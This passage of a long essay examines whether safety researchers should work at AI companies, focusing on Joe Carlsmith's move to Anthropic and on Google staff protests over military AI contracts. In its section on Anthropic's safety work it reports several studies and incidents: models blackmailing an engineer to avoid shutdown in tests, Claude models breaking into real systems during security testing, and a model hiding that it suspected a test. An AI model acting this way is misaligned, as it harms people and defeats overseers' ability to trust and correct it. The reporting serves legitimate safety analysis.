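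Even a job that does more good than harm might be wrong to take. On this question, Carlsmith relied mostly on intuition. It seemed to him that Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, two safety researchers at Anthropic, were right to work there. His essay offers little further argument for readers who don't share that intuition. But if he is right about even one of them, Anthropic doing net harm would not by itself show that nobody should work there.

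### The objections he listed

Carlsmith bases his view that Anthropic does net good partly on imagining the AI industry without it. He warned in a footnote that this can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be at OpenAI, contributing to the AI race. Others might be testing models for a government or doing research at a charity, in which case Anthropic has deprived those places of their work.

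The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, holds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. If AI safety mainly requires competence and people who care about it, he thinks Anthropic could manage it. If it requires much more, he finds the outlook grim for everyone. So whether Anthropic does net good depends partly on how hard alignment is, which doesn't depend on how well its staff behave.

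Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make an even more pessimistic argument in *AI Safety*, using the analogy of a climber. A climber who is certain to fall will fall further if good equipment lets him climb higher first. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail disastrously, safety work may only let companies build something more powerful before it does. The argument depends on disaster being certain, and Carlsmith did not think it was. The argument is more troubling for work that fixes the faults of today's models without helping with later ones, because such work can encourage a company to keep building more powerful models.

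Some people who share Carlsmith's fears think the priority should be capability restraint, or agreed or enforced limits on how fast or how far companies make AI more powerful. They would rather work for it from outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith supported restraint but did not want everyone to work only on that. He argued that restraint gives people more time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He added that companies can promote restraint themselves by sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right laws.

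Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Its chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026. But a draft bill that leaked from the company would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than no bill.

A critic of the essay objected that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, a diplomat or a public communicator, perhaps with an academic audience. Carlsmith had said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. He was entitled to keep it private, but readers can't check the comparison that matters most for his choice. In a footnote, he wrote that if he left Anthropic, it would most likely be to do better work elsewhere, rather than because of an ethical objection to working at an AI company.

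Carlsmith had less to say about the concentration of talent at Anthropic, which already employs a large share of the people who specialise in AI safety. That can lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the whole field exposed if the company goes wrong. A researcher may also do more good where there are fewer of them. Carlsmith accepted that these were real drawbacks. He thought his own opportunity was better at Anthropic than elsewhere, and admitted that he was otherwise "biting the bullet". This reply may justify joining Anthropic to work on the constitution, which he could hardly help write from anywhere else, but it would not justify joining for a researcher whose work a university or a government institute could also use.

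Carlsmith also worried that the job would restrict what he could say. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would get approval for writing about his work there, but could publish on anything else as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated. If he could no longer write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

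His output suggests the arrangement worked, at least at first. Carlsmith published essays or talks in December, January, March and April. In the March essay, he argued that a private company that wants to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He thought it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the company met clear standards. An employee under heavy pressure would be unlikely to publish such an argument.

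On the other hand, he needs approval on the subject he now knows best. He also had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, although several Anthropic employees had. He said he wanted to think through its demand for strong public support and might still sign. His reason is plausible, and nothing suggests that Anthropic pressed him. But outsiders can't tell how many essays he decides against writing.

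Carlsmith's last worry was that taking the job would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt, which he hoped to prevent by publishing his disagreements. He thought he was considerably more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He did feel better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, so part of the signal was accurate. One commenter hoped his inside view would help people judge how far to trust the company.

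That hope depends on what he reports, and he said he wouldn't feel obliged to speak out every time he disagreed. The essay is also very long, and many of its most critical remarks are in footnotes. Most people who hear that a well-known writer on AI risk has joined Anthropic will never read those remarks. He has probably done as much as a new employee reasonably could to prevent a misunderstanding, but he can't have prevented all of it.

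### If a less careful rival would build it anyway

Carlsmith did not think medical or economic benefits could justify building superintelligence with today's understanding of how to control it. The only viable justification he saw was that somebody else might build it anyway. He added that people can misuse this reason, for instance by saying that others will build it and they want to be "part of the action".

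Carlsmith worked through a simple version of the argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you know your rival will rush, building it first lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If you know your rival will hold back, rushing raises the risk by 40 points.

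Carlsmith compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best by cooperating as long as the others do. He says people who talk about the race often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation is much harder to achieve.

A further step shows how sure one would have to be about the rival. Let *q* be the chance that the rival rushes whatever you do, and assume that you always win if you rush. Rushing then carries a 50% risk of extinction. Holding back carries a risk, in per cent, of

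*60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q*

This is below 50 as long as *q* is below 80%. If you would have only an even chance of beating a rival who also rushes, holding back is safer until *q* reaches about 89%. But the result depends heavily on how much a joint slowdown would reduce the risk. If it brought the risk down only to 40% instead of 10%, and you were certain to win by rushing, rushing would be safer once *q* passed 50%. These figures leave out any preference about which country leads afterwards, which would make rushing more attractive.

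The claim that a worse rival will build it anyway is therefore a forecast that people can make come true by acting on it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, on which Carlsmith draws, argues that people who fear AI often dismiss the idea of slowing it down without thinking about it much. Carlsmith agrees that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. But he also points out that some competitors may not believe in the danger and would rush regardless of what anyone else did.

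Carlsmith gives the same answer to people who say that Anthropic should stop because it should follow the rule it wants every company to follow. On some theories of rational choice, you should act as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons as you do, because their decisions will tend to match yours. Carlsmith replies that some companies in the race have said things that suggest they would charge ahead regardless. They don't reason as Anthropic does, so Anthropic's decision to stop wouldn't mean that they would stop too.

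This is a good reply to the demand that Anthropic stop alone, but it applies only to competitors who would never agree to stop. Anthropic's example may still influence companies whose leaders fear a catastrophe, and researchers choosing an employer. If the staff of several companies each believe the others are more reckless, they can all give the same reason for carrying on, and most of them must be wrong about which company is most careful.

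Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or alignment research that it gives away. Readers asked what would show that the time had come, but he had set out no conditions in the essay. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at Anthropic, has said that no single level of capability would decide it for him. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. If he wasn't sure what the model wanted, he would ask whether stopping might persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. That may be the right question for an executive, but it gives an employee no definite sign to watch for.

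A rival's recklessness might justify Anthropic's existence without justifying any particular job there. A new employee still has to ask what she would add.

### How much a hire would have to achieve

The formula for a job's net value can show how high the bar is. All the figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose a year of a safety researcher's work speeds Anthropic up by 1/5,000 of a year, or about 1.75 hours, which is close to an equal share for one employee in a company of 5,300. If dangerous AI then arrives 1.75 hours earlier, and each lost month (about 730 hours) adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, much as in the capabilities engineer's example, the extra risk is

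*(1.75 ÷ 730) × 0.1 percentage points ≈ 2.4 in a million*

The job does net good only if her safety work cuts the risk by more than that. If she could cut it by 5 in a million in a job outside the company, she would need to cut it by more than 7.4 in a million at Anthropic for joining to be the better choice.

The table gives figures, all in millionths, for a researcher whose work at Anthropic would cut the risk by 8 in a million.

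| Assumption | Harm from speed | Harm from legitimacy | Cut needed to beat the outside job | Result for a cut of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2.4 | 0 | 7.4 | Better by 0.6 |
| She lends a little legitimacy | 2.4 | 1 | 8.4 | Worse by 0.4 |
| A lost month adds 0.01 points | 0.2 | 0 | 5.2 | Better by 2.8 |
| A lost month adds 0.5 points | 12 | 0 | 17 | Worse by 9 |

On the starting figures, the researcher should join, but only just. The answer reverses if the legitimacy she lends the company adds 1 in a million to the risk, and even a small effect on legislation could add that much. Suppose a new law would cut the risk by 1 percentage point. If her presence at the company makes the law less likely to pass by 1 in 10,000, that alone adds 1 in a million to the risk. In the last row, her work for Anthropic adds 4 in a million to the risk overall, so she should refuse the job even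 if she has no other offer.

These figures may overstate the harm from speed. Someone else in her job might have sped the company up almost as much, and if a rival is ahead of Anthropic, her 1.75 hours may not bring dangerous AI forward at all. If a lead for Anthropic made the world safer, the speed would be a benefit. People who think Anthropic is the most careful company in the race will find the job much easier to justify, so they have reason to examine that belief closely.

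Carlsmith's March essay offers a rough way to judge how much a lost month matters. He asked how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he put the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both, so delaying it has a downside. He concluded that a delay is worthwhile if each year reduces AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, and he thought this would be quite easy to achieve, at least for the first few years.

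The invented figure of 0.1 points a month comes to 1.2 points a year, slightly above the top of that range. Carlsmith was describing an ideal slowdown that everyone observes, so his numbers don't measure the harm from a few hours' progress at one company. But someone who agrees with him about the value of delay should not assume that the harm from speeding up is negligible.

More than two-thirds of the starting bar comes from the outside job, though, rather than the harm done at Anthropic, so the comparison Carlsmith kept private matters a great deal. A researcher with no good alternative needs to clear only 2.4, while one who could do excellent work for a government might need to clear 20 or 30.

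It is hard to say whether any one researcher can cut the risk by 7.4 in a million. In an online debate about such jobs, one defender imagined somebody raising the chance of success from 20% to 20.01%, which is 100 in a million, far more than the 7.4 required. A critic replied that faster progress at the company might take time away from researchers elsewhere who had a better chance of success. Dividing a team's total effect among its members gives a smaller figure. If all of Anthropic's safety work cuts the risk by 1 percentage point and 1,000 people contribute equally, each of them cuts it by 10 in a million. If the work cuts the risk by half a point, each cuts it by only 5 in a million, and the researcher should take the outside job. No existing test could distinguish a one-point cut from a half-point cut, but Anthropic's results so far give some idea of what the work can do.

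### What Anthropic's safety work has achieved

Anthropic published the new constitution on 21 January 2026, about two months after Carlsmith was due to start. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though they accept that Claude may not always live up to it. Of the two lead authors, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, according to the acknowledgements in Askell and Carlsmith's online edition. The other contributors included Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Karnofsky and several Claude models. Anthropic would clearly have published some constitution without Carlsmith, so *G*, the good he did from within, is whatever improvement his writing made.

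Anyone, including other companies, may copy the constitution without permission. Whether such a document makes a model safer depends on training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this by placing older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked at least as well with far less text, and also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the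 rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

These results are impressive, and they support Carlsmith's hope that the content of such a document can matter. They are the work of eleven authors, including Askell, Hubinger and Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, but not Carlsmith. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in the month Carlsmith joined, so the improvement began without him.

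Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own, and that they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also say current models aren't capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. A fall from 65% to 19% on such a test therefore can't be converted into a reduction in extinction risk.

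By the end of the year, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had become less hopeful about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the May experiments, which also found that some methods generalize much better than others. But Lindsey had seen seven more months of evidence, including evidence from stronger models and real incidents.

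In four of those incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One of the models was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). So better training did not reliably prevent such behaviour, at least at that stage.

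Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the test in 9 of 43 runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: they reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A good constitution ought to discourage both faults. But Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and published what it found, which is the kind of conduct Carlsmith hoped for from a careful company.

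Other safety work there has produced tools that outsiders can use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one AI model is trained to describe another's internal state in words, and a further model is trained to reconstruct that state from the description. The reconstruction works only if the description contains the right information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Good test scores are less reassuring if the model behaved well because it suspected a test. The researchers, who include Daniel Ziegler, one of the signers of the Right to Warn letter, needed access to an unreleased model to discover this, and they then released their code for free.

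A new researcher may have less to add if AI can do part of her job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The researchers might have done better with more time, and the agents had benchmarks for measuring their success. No such benchmark exists for deciding what values an AI model should have, so Carlsmith's work would be harder to automate. But a safety researcher who planned to fix known faults should lower her estimate of *G*.

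Soon after Carlsmith arrived, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. He first wrote the piece for his colleagues at Anthropic, so pessimists there could at least make their case internally.

Outside reviewers later drew a similar distinction. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, agreed that this was probably true. But in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the company's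 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They reviewed only that report, so Anthropic may have had better evidence that it did not include.

This finding matters more than any of the test scores when weighing the good of the work against the harm. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, alignment training has not yet prevented much catastrophic risk, and nearly all its value lies in what it will do for stronger models. That value could be very large, but a researcher who joins for that reason is relying on methods that, according to Lindsey, often fail to generalise, and is working for a company that is helping to build those stronger models.

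She is also relying on Anthropic to notice when a model has become too dangerous, under the rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before joining, Carlsmith noted complaints that Anthropic had quietly weakened the policy. It had trained models that required stronger safeguards without first defining the promised warning-sign tests for the next level, and it had stopped requiring protection against theft by employees with access to the models. He thought the changes might have been reasonable, but said they showed how little one can rely on voluntary policies as competition grows.

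Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to the policy, including new thresholds for AI that can automate AI research or help develop new biological and chemical weapons. New thresholds can be better than the old ones, because the early ones were partly guesses. But Anthropic sets and revises the thresholds and also decides whether its models have crossed them, and it loses money if they have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

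METR could reach that conclusion because Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and a great deal of other unpublished data. Anthropic also had the right to block METR's October review, but let it appear without removing anything. Carlsmith had listed setting a good example in evaluating danger as one thing that might make Anthropic worth having, and Anthropic did so here. It will face a harder test when reviewers with the same access conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

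## Google and military AI: changing a company through collective protest

Carlsmith hoped to influence Anthropic mainly through his own work, whereas thousands of Google employees tried to change their company together in 2018. They got Google to give up a military contract and to promise not to design AI for weapons, though the promise lasted six years and eight months.

### The campaign against Project Maven

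Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, which could help the military choose targets. Google joined it in 2017 without telling most of its staff. Employees found out early in 2018 and wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 people signed the letter. They warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", according to the excerpts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

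The signers also anticipated the argument that another company would do the work if Google didn't. They answered that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the contract no less risky for Google (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). They wanted to protect Google's reputation and values as well as prevent drone strikes, so part of their case would hold even if another supplier took over.

Google at first defended the contract. A spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the project, which it called "non-offensive" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*). The Week's *Project Maven* reports that Google also told staff the Pentagon was using only open-source software available to any cloud customer. But software that recognises objects for an analyst can also help someone find a target. Some 400 academics backed the staff, and about a dozen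 employees resigned.

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March. Six days later Pichai published AI principles. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* lists the uses he ruled out, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that breaks international norms. The staff had asked for more. Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that Google still intended to work with the military.

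The principles had some effect at first. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

### Why Google gave way

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, reviewed six years of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power of people whose skills were scarce. Nine Google engineers used that power in 2018 when they refused to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive government work. Bloomberg reported that Google postponed the feature.

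The contract was also small. Greene told staff it was worth $9 million, and leaked emails suggested at least $15 million, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion that year. The publicity was bad for a company whose motto had been "Don't be evil". The employees' threat to leave was credible because some had already left and the others could easily find work elsewhere.

These conditions fit into a rough inequality. A company has a financial reason to give way when

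*departures × cost of each + damage from publicity > value of the contract + penalty for refusing it*

If each lost engineer cost Google $500,000 in hiring and delay (an invented figure), 30 departures would cancel out a $15 million contract, even if all of it were profit. Thirty is fewer than one in a hundred of the people who signed, so Google would have had to fear losing only a small share of them. But the leaked emails also showed that Google's sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. To match that, 500 people would have had to leave, or one in eight. Finding out about the contract while it was still small therefore helped the protesters a great deal.

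### What protest cost insiders

Signing a letter with 4,000 colleagues was fairly safe, but other kinds of protest were riskier. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the protest against Maven, left in 2019 after saying that Google had retaliated against her for her activism. Google denied this.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to colleagues. Google ended her employment at once. Gebru says Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, said it had accepted her resignation. Dean also said the paper ignored research on reducing the harms it described.

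Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised that Gebru's departure had made some staff doubt their place at Google, but she did not get her job back. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethics team with Gebru, leaving the team without either leader. Mitchell had been searching her own emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company. The paper was still published and became one of the best-known criticisms of large language models. The dispute probably brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

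The dismissals of 2024 followed a more disruptive protest. Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the protesters' count, about 50 in all. Google said they had blocked colleagues from working, and that it had confirmed the personal involvement of everyone it dismissed. The organisers said some of them had taken no part in the occupation.

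Google maintains that Nimbus does not cover highly sensitive or classified military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids either company to shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular parts of the government. Google could satisfy its staff in 2018 by letting a contract lapse, but doing something similar with Nimbus would have meant breaking the contract, so the protesters were demanding a much larger concession.

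### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, senior vice-president James Manyika and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said the principles needed updating because AI had developed quickly since 2018. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the new version promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It no longer ruled out any particular military use.

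A year later, Anthropic's experience showed that insisting on such limits could harm a company. Its contract terms with the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI made possible.

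The refusal was narrower than the one Google's staff had wanted in 2018. As of January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. The two restrictions were also only promises in a contract, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or prevent violations.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

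Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reports. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse (2026) thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

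OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the contract contained the same limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it also accepted "all lawful use", which left room for interpretation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). More than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter asking both companies to refuse such terms (WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*).

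Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI a week later. OpenAI said she handled hardware and operations within its robotics division and did not lead the division, though early headlines called her its robotics chief. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her complaint that surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She did not oppose military AI in general. OpenAI answered that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

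The protest at OpenAI had some effect. After staff dissent and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance. He found no such guarantee in the contract Google signed two months later.

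### Google signs

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent those two months trying to prevent it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) explains that he did not think Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. Google depended on a few people it could hardly replace, most importantly Jeff Dean, by then its chief scientist. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms.

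About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean, and several senior employees indicated they would back Dean if he took a stand. Turner wanted the threat itself to come from one person. He thought that if it depended on several people, Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, the others would lose confidence, and the coalition would collapse.

Dean did act publicly in March, when he and other staff from Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the brief and because Google had dropped Maven in 2018. Turner probably contributed to this reluctance, since he had recruited 8 of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind and introduced Dean to the brief. But it did not make Google's leaders any less willing to sign with the Pentagon.

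On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google confirmed the next day that it had signed a contract with the Pentagon. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that nothing obliges the Pentagon to comply. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The company said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified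 projects* (2026).

Turner left. He also objected that Google's staff cannot read a model's written reasoning on a classified military network, and having trained people read that reasoning is one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model. This should worry the researcher who builds tests for deception, because unless the military learns to do it, her safeguards may be missing where a misbehaving model could do the most damage.

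René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned, saying management had "lost its moral compass". In London, DeepMind staff began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI company (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

More people left in October. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had stopped working the day after the April announcement and took sick leave and holiday before resigning. In her farewell letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm.

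Liguori, who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, told Breese that she now saw this work as "building the nice face of the devil". Her project was harmless and probably useful, but Google could point to work like hers when people asked what its AI was for. So employees outside safety teams can also cause harm by lending a company legitimacy, *L* in the formula.

In its reply to the BBC, Google said that it reviews all government contracts under its AI principles, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Liguori said that people at Google were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. In *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report, 王 (2026) also quotes her as saying that in principle she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Breese credits her with helping to force a change in how Google silences former staff.

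### What had changed since 2018

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who signed | Over 4,000 of about 85,000 | About 1,000 of more than 180,000 |
| Money at stake | A contract worth $9 million to $15 million | Future Pentagon work, and the risk of a blacklisting |
| Other suppliers | Many companies were interested | Seven others agreed to similar deals |
| Publicity | Attention fell mainly on Google | Attention had already fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI |
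| Organising | Staff used open mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed many of these |
| Resignations | About a dozen before Google gave way | A handful, mostly after Google had signed |

The proportion of staff who signed had fallen from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. Some employees who did not sign may have supported the contract, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the letter or even the deal, because Google had not announced it internally.

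Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the same reporter that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some of them. She also thought Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion. Top AI researchers still had bargaining power because rivals were eager to hire them. But there were far fewer of them than ordinary engineers, whose threats now worried Google less.

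The biggest change was probably the penalty for refusing. Suppose Google's leaders saw a 10% chance of a blacklisting that would cost $5 billion, for an expected penalty of $500 million. If each lost engineer still costs $500,000, then 1,000 people would have to leave to match that penalty, as many as had signed the letter by early May. Losing a single scientist would have the same effect if it set Gemini back by $500 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Turner concentrated on Dean.

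Turner wanted to persuade Dean and the other executives from inside, so he avoided journalists throughout the campaign and gave up the publicity that had helped in 2018. He had also first asked only for protections for Americans, to match Anthropic's demands, and later regretted conceding so much before negotiations began.

### How often protest succeeds

Nobody has reliable figures on how often employees' objections succeed, because most stay inside the company and the public hears mainly about large campaigns. The best evidence on ordinary objections is discouraging. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Money, job insecurity and company incentives limited what they could do, and even fairly powerful engineers often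 could not resolve their concerns. The sample was small, and people with concerns may have been more likely to take part, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

Public campaigns have had mixed results. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over sexual harassment, and within days the company stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration. A few months later Microsoft employees asked their company to cancel a $480 million contract for army headsets, but its chief executive refused. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Staff had been protesting for months, and the company had dismissed several of them, but its president credited the newspaper's reporting.

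The Microsoft case suggests that protest is still possible without the advantages of 2018 if someone can prove a specific misuse. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan argue in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* that workers deserve a say partly because they know the systems closely. Google's classified contract keeps much of that knowledge from them. An engineer who improves Gemini will probably never learn whether the Pentagon has used it to choose a target, so she cannot bring her managers or a newspaper the evidence that might persuade the company.

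### What seven years were worth

Google's withdrawal did not stop Project Maven. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the programme in 2017, according to Fortune (2018), so the Pentagon had other candidates. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, took over the work (Intelligibberish, *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work*, 2026). By February 2024, American officers were using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

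So the protest delayed the technology only for as long as other suppliers needed to match what Google would have built. If that took nine months, the delay was nine months, even though the pledge lasted almost seven years. Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. The protest was much more successful at keeping Google out of targeting than at keeping AI out of it.

Even for Google, the pledge ruled out less than it seemed to. While it was in force, the company signed the Nimbus contract and, in 2022, won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Neither was for a weapon, so Google could say both were consistent with its principles.

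Some of the protest's effects outlasted the pledge. The Pentagon was reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 partly because of the 2018 protest. In February 2026, a year after removing the pledge, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms following an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The 2018 principles may have contributed to that review. If so, the protest left Google with a habit of refusing the most obvious weapons work, which would be worth having even though it doesn't cover general-purpose contracts.

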